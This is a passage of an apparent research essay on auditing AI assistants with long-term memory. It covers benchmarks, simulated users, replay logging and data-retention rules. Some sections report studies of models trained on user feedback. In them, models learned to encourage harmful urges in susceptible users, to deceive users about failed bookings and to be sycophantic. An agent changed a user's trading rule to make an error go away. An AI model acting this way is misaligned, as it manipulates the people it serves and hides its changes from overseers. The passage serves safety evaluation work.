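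Live histories also make failures harder to explain, since a fact may be missing from memory only because the assistant never gave the user a reason to mention it. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 50 simulated users 31 hidden traits each and found that conversations diverged between memory systems even when the tasks were identical. When a trait was missing from memory, the researchers checked the transcript to see whether the user had revealed it. Without this check, an auditor may blame the memory system for failing to store something the user never said.

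### Memories that become less safe

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested safety over three rounds of related questions. They filled the memory with correct entries and misleading ones, such as a story about coffee curing a migraine. After each round, the system saved its own answer as a new memory. In one version, it also saved feedback from a simulated user who rewarded risky shortcuts and complained about caution. The benchmark had 108 advice questions on subjects such as health and finance, and 83 tasks that required tools.

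These are the average shares of unsafe responses across nine models:

| Tasks | Biased feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | No | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice | Yes | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tool use | No | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tool use | Yes | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

The paper's summary gives 71.6% for the first round of the feedback condition, which makes the later rise look steeper. The average of its results for individual models, 75.4%, is more plausible because no feedback had arrived by then.

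The rise from round to round is weak evidence that memory became more dangerous, because the later questions were harder. Xie and colleagues gave three of the models the advice questions without any memory, and their average failure rate still rose from 40% to 51%. With memory and biased feedback, their failure rate rose from 79% to 86%, so the gap between the two conditions shrank slightly. On the tool tasks, the two models tested without memory failed about as often as they did with it.

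Comparing the same round with and without feedback avoids this problem. By round 3, feedback had added 10 percentage points on the advice questions and 6 on the tool tasks. A test that stopped after round 1 would have missed both effects and overrated a repair that let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and correct its memories. With that repair, the model failed on 19% of advice questions in round 1 with or without feedback, but by round 3 it failed on 30% with feedback and 14% without.

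These results show that users' reactions can make a memory less safe within three exchanges. The researchers planted the misleading entries and told the simulated user to prefer shortcuts, so the results don't establish how often this happens.

### Why fixed histories can look good enough

Fixed histories share the main advantages of the stateless test, because they take little effort to reuse and are the same for every model. Simulating six months of conversation takes far more, and an unrealistic message early on can affect everything after it. Using logs from another assistant is also difficult, because the importance weights that correct for differences between the two assistants multiply over turns. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the weights with a learned simulator in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, but the simulator's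 errors can also carry over from one step to the next.

The best evidence that fixed histories are adequate comes from OpenAI's replay experiments. Williams and colleagues found that using an earlier model's conversations introduced relatively small errors and that simulating several turns brought no meaningful gain. But the extra turns continued a single conversation, and the researchers call their method a single-turn approximation that may not capture how users and the model adapt to each other. They also first looked at GPT-5.4's real failure rates less than seven weeks after filing their pre-release forecasts, when many users' histories would still have come mostly from earlier models.

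A forecast could pass such a check and still miss a serious loop. Suppose each user has 20 conversations a month. In each conversation, the old model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of saying something that permanently moves the user into a badly affected group, while the new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance. As in the earlier example, both models give harmful answers 20% of the time to affected users and 0.1% of the time to everyone else. The remarks that change a user look harmless, so the judge doesn't count them.

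All users start unaffected and spend six months with the old model before the company releases the new one:

| | Users affected | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the old model's histories | 2.4% | 0.57% |
| New model after five conversations per user | 2.9% | 0.67% |
| New model after six months | 13.4% | 2.8% |

Soon after the release, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.2, less than OpenAI's median error of 1.5. Six months later, the real rate is almost five times the forecast. A larger sample of old histories would not help, because the two models behave identically on any fixed history and differ only in how often they create affected users.

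An auditor could look for this by following users who start with the new model and plotting the failure rate against the number of conversations they have had. Grading the harmless-looking remarks might give an earlier warning, but only if the auditor already knows which remarks change people.

### Systems that change what people want

Researchers who study recommender systems faced this problem earlier. A recommender can improve its results by finding what people like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring such changes before a new recommender is deployed.

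Let xₜ be the item a user picks at step t, described by its features, and uₜ the value the user places on each feature at that time. The value of the item to the user is xₜ·uₜ. Let uₜ* be the preferences the same user would have had after a change that the auditor considers safe. The measure is:

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ*]

Suppose someone's interest would normally be 0.6 for sport and 0.4 for politics, but the recommender has moved it to 0.1 and 0.9. A political video is now worth 0.9 to them instead of 0.4. An ordinary measure of engagement would count this as a success of 0.9, while D would be 0.5, the difference between the two values.

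Carroll and colleagues used the way preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random as one possible safe baseline. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender optimized only for the next click did this less, and the long-term recommender scored 35% worse on the measure. A model trained on users' past choices predicted these changes almost as well as one given the simulation's true rules.

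Carroll and colleagues simulated all their users and noted that nobody had yet measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice. The method also has to predict how people will respond to histories that only the new system would create. Carroll and colleagues hoped that data from many different past systems would make this possible. For an assistant, the auditor would also need a baseline, such as the views of similar people who use it without memory. People also change their minds for good reasons, so a large D is a reason to investigate but not proof of harm.

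*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, showed that a language model can learn to exploit susceptible people. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their urges, the model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

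Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety data to training did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in another the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began persuading users not to book at all.

In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour appeared in a single answer, so an auditor with fixed histories from susceptible users could have caught it. The feedback loop occurred during training, when users' ratings shaped the next version of the model. The 2024 experiment therefore supports testing on a representative set of users more strongly than testing over long periods. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

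Some evidence of the general danger has since come from real users. OpenAI trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, but other changes may also have contributed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feedback better by training a small Llama model on preferences that people had given two years earlier. They then invited 530 of those people back to compare it with other versions, without telling them which was which. Participants preferred the trained models, which were also more sycophantic and did more to build a relationship with the user. Models trained on everyone's preferences together did almost as well as personalised ones. The study confirms that real people's ratings can reward sycophancy, but not that models learn to single out a susceptible minority.

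### Do simulated users react like real ones?

If an auditor can't wait six months for real histories, a language model can play the user and generate simulated ones in hours. For the assistant and the simulated user to influence each other realistically, the simulated user has to respond to flattery and disagreement as a person would.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in 1,777 real conversations where an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. When GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message, it pushed back 27.1% of the time whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the belief.

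Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, Luna objected 58% of the time, while real users objected 12% of the time. In a test of flattery, such a simulator would often stop the loop by correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. Other simulators did better. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but it pushed back about twice as often overall. A language model classified all these reactions, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

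Simulated users are also easier to deal with in other ways. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, which made the assistant look more successful than it was with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 for similarity to human behaviour and judgement, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

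*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with those of seven simulators. The simulated users gave more praise and revealed more about themselves. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators based on general-purpose models averaged between 309 and 2,102. In a memory audit, simulated users would fill the memory too quickly, which could exaggerate its effect, while their praise could hide the assistant's faults. The auditor can't assume that these errors cancel out.

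Randomly assigning simulated users to two assistants doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model simulating him may play a serious athlete, while with the other coach it may play someone who rarely exercises. A difference in satisfaction could then come from differences between the simulated men rather than between the coaches.

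Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking about facts that no coach could have changed, such as the user's race. If the answers differ between the two groups, the simulation has changed who the users are. Specifying more of the relevant facts at the start reduces the drift. Drift would be especially troublesome in a simulation of several months, because an auditor who finds that a user has changed needs to know whether the change came from the assistant or from drift in the simulation.

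*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants. Kirk and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulated group ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real one. But GPT-4o predicted individual judgements far less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow, and its conversations covered different topics from theirs. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing between two assistants, but not for identifying which people either would harm.

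These comparisons are also short. The real conversations in Liu and colleagues' study averaged seven user messages, and participants in PRISM-X had about five turns with the models. AMemGym's simulated users kept their facts consistent 99.2% of the time across many sessions, but that doesn't show that a real person would have reacted the same way. To estimate how fast a harmful loop develops, auditors need evidence from people over the same length of time.

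### What a long trial with real users would add

Chat logs can show long relationships but not what caused them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who wanted long conversations may have invited romance.

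The same doubt applies to a four-week study of ChatGPT summarised in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but participants decided how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more.

A trial could avoid this by randomly assigning consenting adults with new accounts to assistant A or B for six months, with no updates during that time. At the end, the researchers would freeze each person's memory and have both assistants answer new questions from both groups' histories, without showing anyone the answers. Write F(B, A) for the failure rate of assistant B on the histories of group A. Then:

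F(B, B) − F(A, A) = [F(B, A) − F(A, A)] + [F(B, B) − F(B, A)]

The left side is the full difference between the assistants after six months. A test with fixed histories measures the first bracket but misses the second. Because users were randomly assigned to the assistants, any difference between the two sets of histories beyond sampling error comes from the assistants.

If A and B were the old and new models in the earlier calculation, both would fail on 0.57% of questions from group A's histories, so the first bracket would be zero. B would fail on 2.35% of questions from group B's histories, so the second bracket would be 1.8 percentage points. With one answer per person, the trial would need about 710 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, plus extra people to cover dropouts.

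The trial could also test the simulators by giving each participant a simulated counterpart and checking whether the two histories develop in similar ways. It should measure what happens outside the chat, too. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a chatbot talked to people who had posted toxic comments. A sizeable minority reflected on their behaviour, and some said they were willing to change. But the researchers found no difference between the participants' later behaviour and that of a control group, and whether a conversation was hostile or reflective did not predict what the person did next.

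Such a trial would take too long to help a company decide whether to release a model, and the company might replace the model before the six months were over. The trial could still show how much error fixed histories introduce for one pair of assistants, and whether simulated users would have revealed it. The researchers would need to watch for harm and stop early if one assistant proved dangerous. They would probably exclude people in crisis, so the result could understate how strong the loop is for the users most at risk.

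## What must be recorded for an audit to be repeated

An auditor can test two assistants on the same history, or retest last month's version of one, only if someone has kept that history and that version. How much to keep depends on whether the auditor wants to reconstruct what happened, rerun the same system to see how much its answers vary, or change one part to see its effect.

To reconstruct a past conversation, the auditor needs a record of every input the model received, every tool it used and every answer it gave. The auditor only reads the old answers, so no model has to run. To rerun the conversation, the auditor needs the same version of the system with the same starting memory, so that they can send it the same message many times. To change one part, such as the retrieval rule, the auditor needs everything required for a rerun, plus a record detailed enough to replace that part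 and keep the others fixed.

People confuse these aims partly because researchers use the word "replay" for all of them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) uses it for returning recorded answers without calling a model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses it for running the same system again, and OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays old conversations through a new model. A system can pass Nakajima's kind of replay and still give a different answer the next time a user asks the same question.

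### The record, field by field

To serve all three aims, a company would have to keep the following for each answer:

| Field | What to keep | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of the model and of the software that runs it | A product name can point to a new model next week |
| Prompts | The full standing instructions, tool descriptions and introduction to the memories | Small changes in wording can change the answer |
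| Memory before | A snapshot of every stored entry, with its date and the messages it came from | Nobody can test another retrieval rule without it |
| Retrieval | The search query, the candidates with their scores, and the ones that reached the model | An entry that the system passed over might have prevented the harm |
| Tools | Every call, with its inputs, result, errors and retries | A web search may return something else tomorrow |
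| Sampling | The temperature, random seed and similar settings | They affect how much answers vary by chance |
| Filters | Each filter's version and decision, and any draft it blocked or changed | A safe answer may come from the filter and not the model |
| Time | The date, clock time and time zone that the model received | Requests about "this month" depend on them |
| Random choices | The options, their odds and the outcome, including any A/B test group | Weighted estimates from logs need the odds |
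| Memory after | Every entry that the system added, merged, changed or deleted | The answer may have altered the memory behind the next one |

Existing logs often omit information needed to repeat an audit. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents' logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

A log can also be wrong. Khatchadourian's records list a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests to those models did not set one. When the software could not find a decision in an answer, it recorded a default, and the records do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision had changed between runs, and left their tool results empty.

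An auditor should log the settings that the model actually received, keep the raw answer next to any label, and mark missing data as missing. Otherwise an empty retrieval field could mean that the search found nothing, that memory was off, or that the recorder failed. The auditor should also record which version of the judge graded the answers, since a new version may grade the same answers differently.

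A company can save one snapshot of an assistant's memory of a user, then save each later change. This lets it rebuild the memory as it stood at any moment without copying all of it for every answer. The company can also save a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals whether a text has changed. But as Khatchadourian points out, a company can't explain the change from the hash alone, so it has to keep both the hash and the text for as long as retention rules allow.

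Outside auditors can record only their own messages, the answers, the time, the settings and whatever the memory page displays. They don't see the retrieved entries, the filters' decisions or the odds of random choices. They can repeat a test on the live product, but they can't fully reconstruct an answer or change a single hidden part.

### Why the transcript is not enough

A transcript contains only the user's messages and the assistant's answers. In the earlier example of the woman who asks for a strict diet, the transcript is the same whether the assistant never saved a note about her eating disorder, saved one but did not retrieve it, or retrieved it and wrote the diet anyway. An auditor who fed the transcript back to the model would also be testing it without anything the assistant had saved about her.

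Khatchadourian measured how much a final answer can leave out, using recorded runs in which AI agents handled the same invented financial cases several times. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs quarantined the faulty record but only one called the tool for alerting a human, a difference that a record of the decisions alone would not show.

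On three compliance alerts, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order in all eight runs, but its decisions differed. Recording the tool names is therefore no substitute for recording the decision. The names also don't show which customer the agent looked up or what the tool returned.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with trading strategies written by AI. An agent can remove an error message by changing the trading rule the user asked for, and the finished code may not reveal the change. The paper's system therefore keeps intermediate outputs, including rejected ones, and the decisions that led from each stage to the next. Memory audits need the same kind of record, because a system may rewrite an entry several times before the model uses it.

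### Why the same input gets different answers

Even a complete record may not let an auditor reproduce an answer word for word. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how it picks one. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same input often produces different answers in practice.

The problem comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Many engineers blamed the graphics chips that run the models, because the chips do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order.

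Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The calculations behind an answer normally run in a fixed order and give identical results for identical inputs. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the additions, which can change the results slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ too.

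The company gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the calculations with versions that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

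This fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced its whole batch through the slower calculations and cut output by 56%. The paper suggests this slowdown may be why companies mostly reserve the technique for debugging and verification.

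There are faster ways to make outputs repeatable. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, and only for requests that need to be repeatable does it then check the text and redo the parts that fail. *CoRun* (2026) found that one type of calculation was up to 36.2 times slower in its batch-independent form. It avoids most of these slow versions by padding every batch to a fixed shape, because most standard calculations then give a token the same result wherever it sits in the batch.

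*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers differed even when requests were sent one at a time rather than in batches, depending on whether the server reused earlier calculations for the beginning of the input. Servers do this to save time when many inputs start with the same text, as they may when an assistant has a long set of standing instructions. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. An auditor should therefore record that software and, where possible, which calculations the server had stored.

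At temperatures above zero, the model also draws tokens at random. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that saving the random seed makes the draw repeatable and consistent arithmetic keeps the probabilities the same, so an exact rerun needs both.

A safety audit seldom needs identical wording, though. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that it is more useful to ask which differences matter for what happens next. They treat two results, y and y′, as equivalent if:

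π(y) = π(y′)

Here π keeps only the relevant properties. In a safety audit, the main property is whether the judge marks the answer as harmful. The auditor can then try to reproduce a failure rate instead of the exact wording of an answer. If a system fails 30% of the time and two auditors each collect 200 answers, their results can easily differ by 5 percentage points even though nothing has changed.

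### Four designs for replay

Nakajima's ActiveGraph software stores everything an agent does in one log. Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) reruns selected steps of a recorded incident. Khatchadourian's DFAH method compares repeated runs. Shah and Kathrotia record every transfer of information between an agent's parts.

| Design | What it is best suited to | What its test used |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveGraph | Reconstructing a run or branching it | One demonstration with three companies |
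| Chronicle | Changing one part | Six short incidents with simulated models |
| DFAH | Measuring variation | 2,957 runs on 100 invented financial cases |
| Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records | Finding the step where a failure began | 240 synthetic runs, half with planted faults |

ActiveGraph only ever adds events to its log. Each event records its time, its type, the component that produced it and usually the earlier event that triggered it. The software computes the agent's current state from these events, so anyone with the log can rebuild the state as it was at any point. It also stores each model response under a hash of the full request and reuses that response when a replay reaches the same request.

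In permissive replay, an edited request goes to the model for a new answer, and everything else comes from the log. In strict replay, the software reruns the agent's code, compares each event with the recorded one and reports the first difference. This can reveal, for instance, that part of the code reads the clock. But the model's answers come from the log, so a successful strict replay proves only that the code around the model is repeatable.

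An auditor can also branch a run at any event and change a setting there. If the change is made at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 on need new model calls. In Nakajima's demonstration, agents researched three companies as investments and produced 671 events, including 103 model calls. Two runs gave identical logs, which was expected because every response was prerecorded. Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph improves an agent's work.

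Chronicle saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer chooses which steps to run live with new code and which to take from the recording. In one incident, an agent received a request worth about $1,000 and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. When Chronicle supplied the model's recorded order and ran the repaired trading tool live, the tool blocked the sale. A test that took every output from the recording would have shown the same sale whether or not the tool had been repaired.

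Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Chronicle's tests flagged 51 of them, and the fully recorded tests flagged none. None of the 141 changes that Chronicle missed let the unsafe action through, because 110 made no difference detectable with these recordings and 31 affected only details that the tests don't check. Recording took 23 microseconds per step. Chronicle can't faithfully reproduce a step that depends on something outside its recorded input, such as a database. Memory retrieval is such a step, so running it live also requires the snapshot.

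DFAH lets an auditor compare runs at several levels: the decision, the set of tools used, their order, their inputs and their results. For an assistant with memory, the auditor could also compare the retrieved entries and the changes to memory. DFAH also distinguishes live reruns, in which tools fetch new data, from controlled reruns, in which tool responses are frozen. The agent may make a tool call that the original run never made, so a controlled rerun needs a rule for handling such calls.

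An audit must also record the number of runs, because it affects how often they all agree. If a system gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs of the same system all agree only 43% of the time. Khatchadourian used eight runs per case for models on local computers and three for models reached over the internet, so the local models had more chances to give inconsistent decisions.

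Of the four designs, only Shah and Kathrotia's keeps separate records for writing memories and for consolidation, in which a system merges or rewrites them. For each new entry, the software records the source messages, the writer and how far the source can be trusted. For consolidation, it also records which entries the new one replaces. This matters because a merged entry can sound more certain than its source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this problem, called authority collapse, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

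Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs and tried to trace each one to the step where it began. They succeeded 98.3% of the time with their full records, 16.7% with a log of tool calls and 10.8% with a standard activity trace. Removing the links between each text and its sources from the full records lowered the success rate to 48.3%. Because they chose both the faults and the record format, the test shows that the records capture the faults they were meant to capture, but not how well they would expose unexpected ones. Only 20 of the 120 faults concerned memory consolidation.

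Making the records takes little time or storage. Most took 12 to 22 microseconds to create and about half a kilobyte to store, so a thousand transfers need about half a megabyte. The full texts that the records point to take more space, and some checks, such as whether a summary has dropped a user's instruction, need an extra model call.

None of the four papers tested its design on real users' memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closer by freezing memory snapshots in simulated offices and real mailboxes, but they tested research systems, not a consumer assistant.

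### A worked audit

Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that he feels so well that he wonders whether he still needs his blood pressure tablets. The assistant advises him to ask his doctor. That night, the memory system saves the entry "Doesn't need blood pressure tablets when he feels well". In October, the company replaces the model and the retrieval rule. In November, the man writes that he feels great and wants a simpler morning routine, and the assistant suggests leaving out the tablets.

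The company's auditor first reconstructs the November answer. The retrieval record shows that ten entries reached the model, including the one about the tablets. Retrieval passed over an older entry saying that the man's doctor had prescribed them after a dangerously high reading. The link back to the March conversation shows that the man was only wondering and that the assistant had urged caution. The auditor has found one fault in how the memory was written, and probably another in retrieval, without generating any new answers.

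The auditor then restores the snapshot from just before the November message, sets the date to that day, supplies the recorded tool results and stops the system from saving anything. Each version of the test produces 200 answers:

| Version | Harmful answers | What the comparison with the unchanged system isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system | 60 (30%) | Nothing yet, but this shows how much answers vary |
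| Memory emptied | 2 (1%) | The whole effect of memory on this request: 29 points |
| Old model, same ten entries | 20 (10%) | The effect of the new model, given these entries: 20 points |
| Old retrieval, new model | 8 (4%) | The effect of the new retrieval rule on this snapshot: 26 points |

A single safe answer with the memory emptied would have meant little, because the unchanged system gives a safe answer 70% of the time.

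Emptying the memory shows that memory matters, but not which entry is responsible. To test the entry about the tablets, the auditor replaces it alone with an irrelevant entry of the same length. The auditor does this after retrieval so that the search doesn't return another entry in its place. If the rate falls to 3%, the tablet entry accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The effects of the new model and the new retrieval rule add up to 46 points, more than the whole failure rate, because each does most of its damage in combination with the other. To separate them, the auditor also runs the old model with the old retrieval rule and finds 4 harmful answers, or 2%. The October changes then raised the rate by 28 points:

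30 − 2 = (10 − 2) + (4 − 2) + 18

The new retrieval rule alone adds 8 points and the new model alone adds 2. The other 18 points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 26) appear only when both are in place. This may be because the old rule usually left the false belief out and the old model usually questioned it. Testing each change separately before the release would have missed most of the harm.

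Restoring the old retrieval rule would reduce failures on this request to 4%, but the false entry would remain in memory and could affect another answer, so the auditor should also rerun the writing step on the March conversation. If the current version still records the man's question as a fact, the company has to repair that step too and look for similar entries in other users' memories.

### What happened to Facebook's 2020 experiment

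To make these comparisons, the auditor needs to know when each part of the system changed. A dispute over Facebook shows how an unreported change can affect the interpretation of even a large randomized experiment.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied consenting users of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The type of feed had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Many readers took the experiment as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation, or at least did little harm.

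Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 emergency changes Meta made to the algorithmic feed during the experiment. Meta designed these "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the 40.9%.

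Because participants were randomly assigned and both groups used Facebook during the same months, the experiment still fairly compared a chronological feed with the algorithm running at the time. But for about half of the study, that was not Facebook's everyday algorithm. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers didn't know about the changes, so they could not tell how much this caveat mattered.

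A rough calculation gives a possible size for the error. If the 24% fall lasted from election day to the end of the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the everyday algorithm would have lowered the untrustworthy share by about 32%. The true figure could be quite different because the two papers use different measures of untrustworthy content and their periods only partly overlap. Bagchi and colleagues do not claim to have corrected the original result.

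The same problem affects a newer study, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which cut volunteers' exposure to such sources by about 70% and found no measurable effects on their attitudes. In UTS's *metabacked research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney objects that the emergency measures had already cleaned up the control group's feeds. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a further reduction, so its null result is weaker evidence about what the same cut would have done in ordinary times.

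Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes, so outsiders can't simply analyse the periods before and after each one. Guess and colleagues registered their study in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows about a study could change its algorithm to improve the result, and they call for consistent disclosure of major changes.

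A trial of memory could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company randomly switches memory off for half of its volunteers. In the first month, 2% of answers with memory and 1% of answers without it are harmful. The company then adds an emergency filter that keeps health facts out of the model's input, and in the second month the rates are 1.2% and 1%. Over both months, memory appears to add 0.6 percentage points, which is wrong for the assistant both with and without the filter. If the record of each answer includes the date and the filter's version, the auditor can report 1 point before the change and 0.2 points after it.

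## Who may see the records, and how long they may be kept

To find out why the assistant suggested leaving out the blood pressure tablets, the auditor needed a conversation from March, a memory entry from that night and a snapshot from November. If the man had deleted his data in April, the company would probably have erased the first two long before anyone knew they mattered. An auditor can repeat a test on a real person's history only if someone keeps that history intact, but privacy law and the product's delete button are meant to let people remove it.

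### Why keep the records, and why delete them

The records are often the only proof of what an assistant told someone. If the man had a stroke after skipping his tablets, his family would need the records for a claim, and the company would need them to look for similar entries in the assistant's memories of other users. Unless it is required to keep them, a company that runs both the assistant and the logs could let damaging evidence be deleted on its ordinary schedule.

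Deletion can also bias every estimate that auditors make from the logs, because people don't delete at random. They may be more likely to delete conversations about their health or about something they regret, which a safety auditor particularly wants to see. If d is the share of answers that users delete, the overall failure rate is:

F = (1 − d) F_kept + d F_deleted

Suppose users delete 10% of answers, and 0.3% of the kept answers and 2.3% of the deleted ones are harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is 0.5%, but an auditor who sees only the surviving logs finds 0.3%. If the auditor knows only how many answers were deleted, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.27% to 10.27%, and a larger sample of surviving logs won't narrow that range.

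One reason to delete an assistant's memory of a person is that it gathers in one place what they have disclosed over months, and a thief, a curious employee or a court may later read it. Removing the name gives little protection. If each fact in a memory is true of one person in ten, and the facts are independent, nine of them narrow a billion users down to about one. Removing the facts as well would protect the person, but those facts are what a memory audit tests. Another reason is that some people who ask an assistant about suicide or abuse would stay silent if they knew they could never delete the conversation.

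When measuring failure rates, a company can reduce the conflict by grading a random sample of answers within hours of producing them and keeping only the totals. In the example, this would give the correct 0.5% without keeping any conversation that a user wanted deleted. It doesn't help when a harm comes to light months later, as with the tablets. In those cases someone has to decide whose interest comes first, and so far legislators and courts have decided this piecemeal.

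### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and requires the companies that supply or use them to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to an unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

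A general chat assistant is not normally high-risk, so most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude will fall outside these duties even after 2027. Six months would also have been too short in the tablets case, where the harm came eight months after the faulty memory.

One provision of the amendment bears directly on audits of memory. It lets companies whose systems are not high-risk use sensitive data, such as health records, to find and correct bias, as companies with high-risk systems already could. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Parliament and Council kept the existing conditions. A company may use the data only if synthetic or anonymous data would not work, may not pass it to others, and must delete it after correcting the bias. A company could therefore check whether its assistant gives worse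 advice to disabled people, but it could not show the sensitive data to an outside auditor or keep it to repeat the test.

Regulators have more power than auditors. Since July, the EU's AI Office has been able to request information, run evaluations and impose fines under the amended AI Act. NetLaw's *The EU AI Act is already changing* adds that the office alone now supervises certain AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines.

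The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, lets people request a copy of their personal data (Article 15) and, in many circumstances, have it erased (Article 17). Article 17 has exceptions for legal obligations, legal claims, and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. A company might use the research exception for a well-defined safety study, but it would struggle to justify keeping every conversation in case someone wants to study it later. Neither article gives an auditor access to another person's data.

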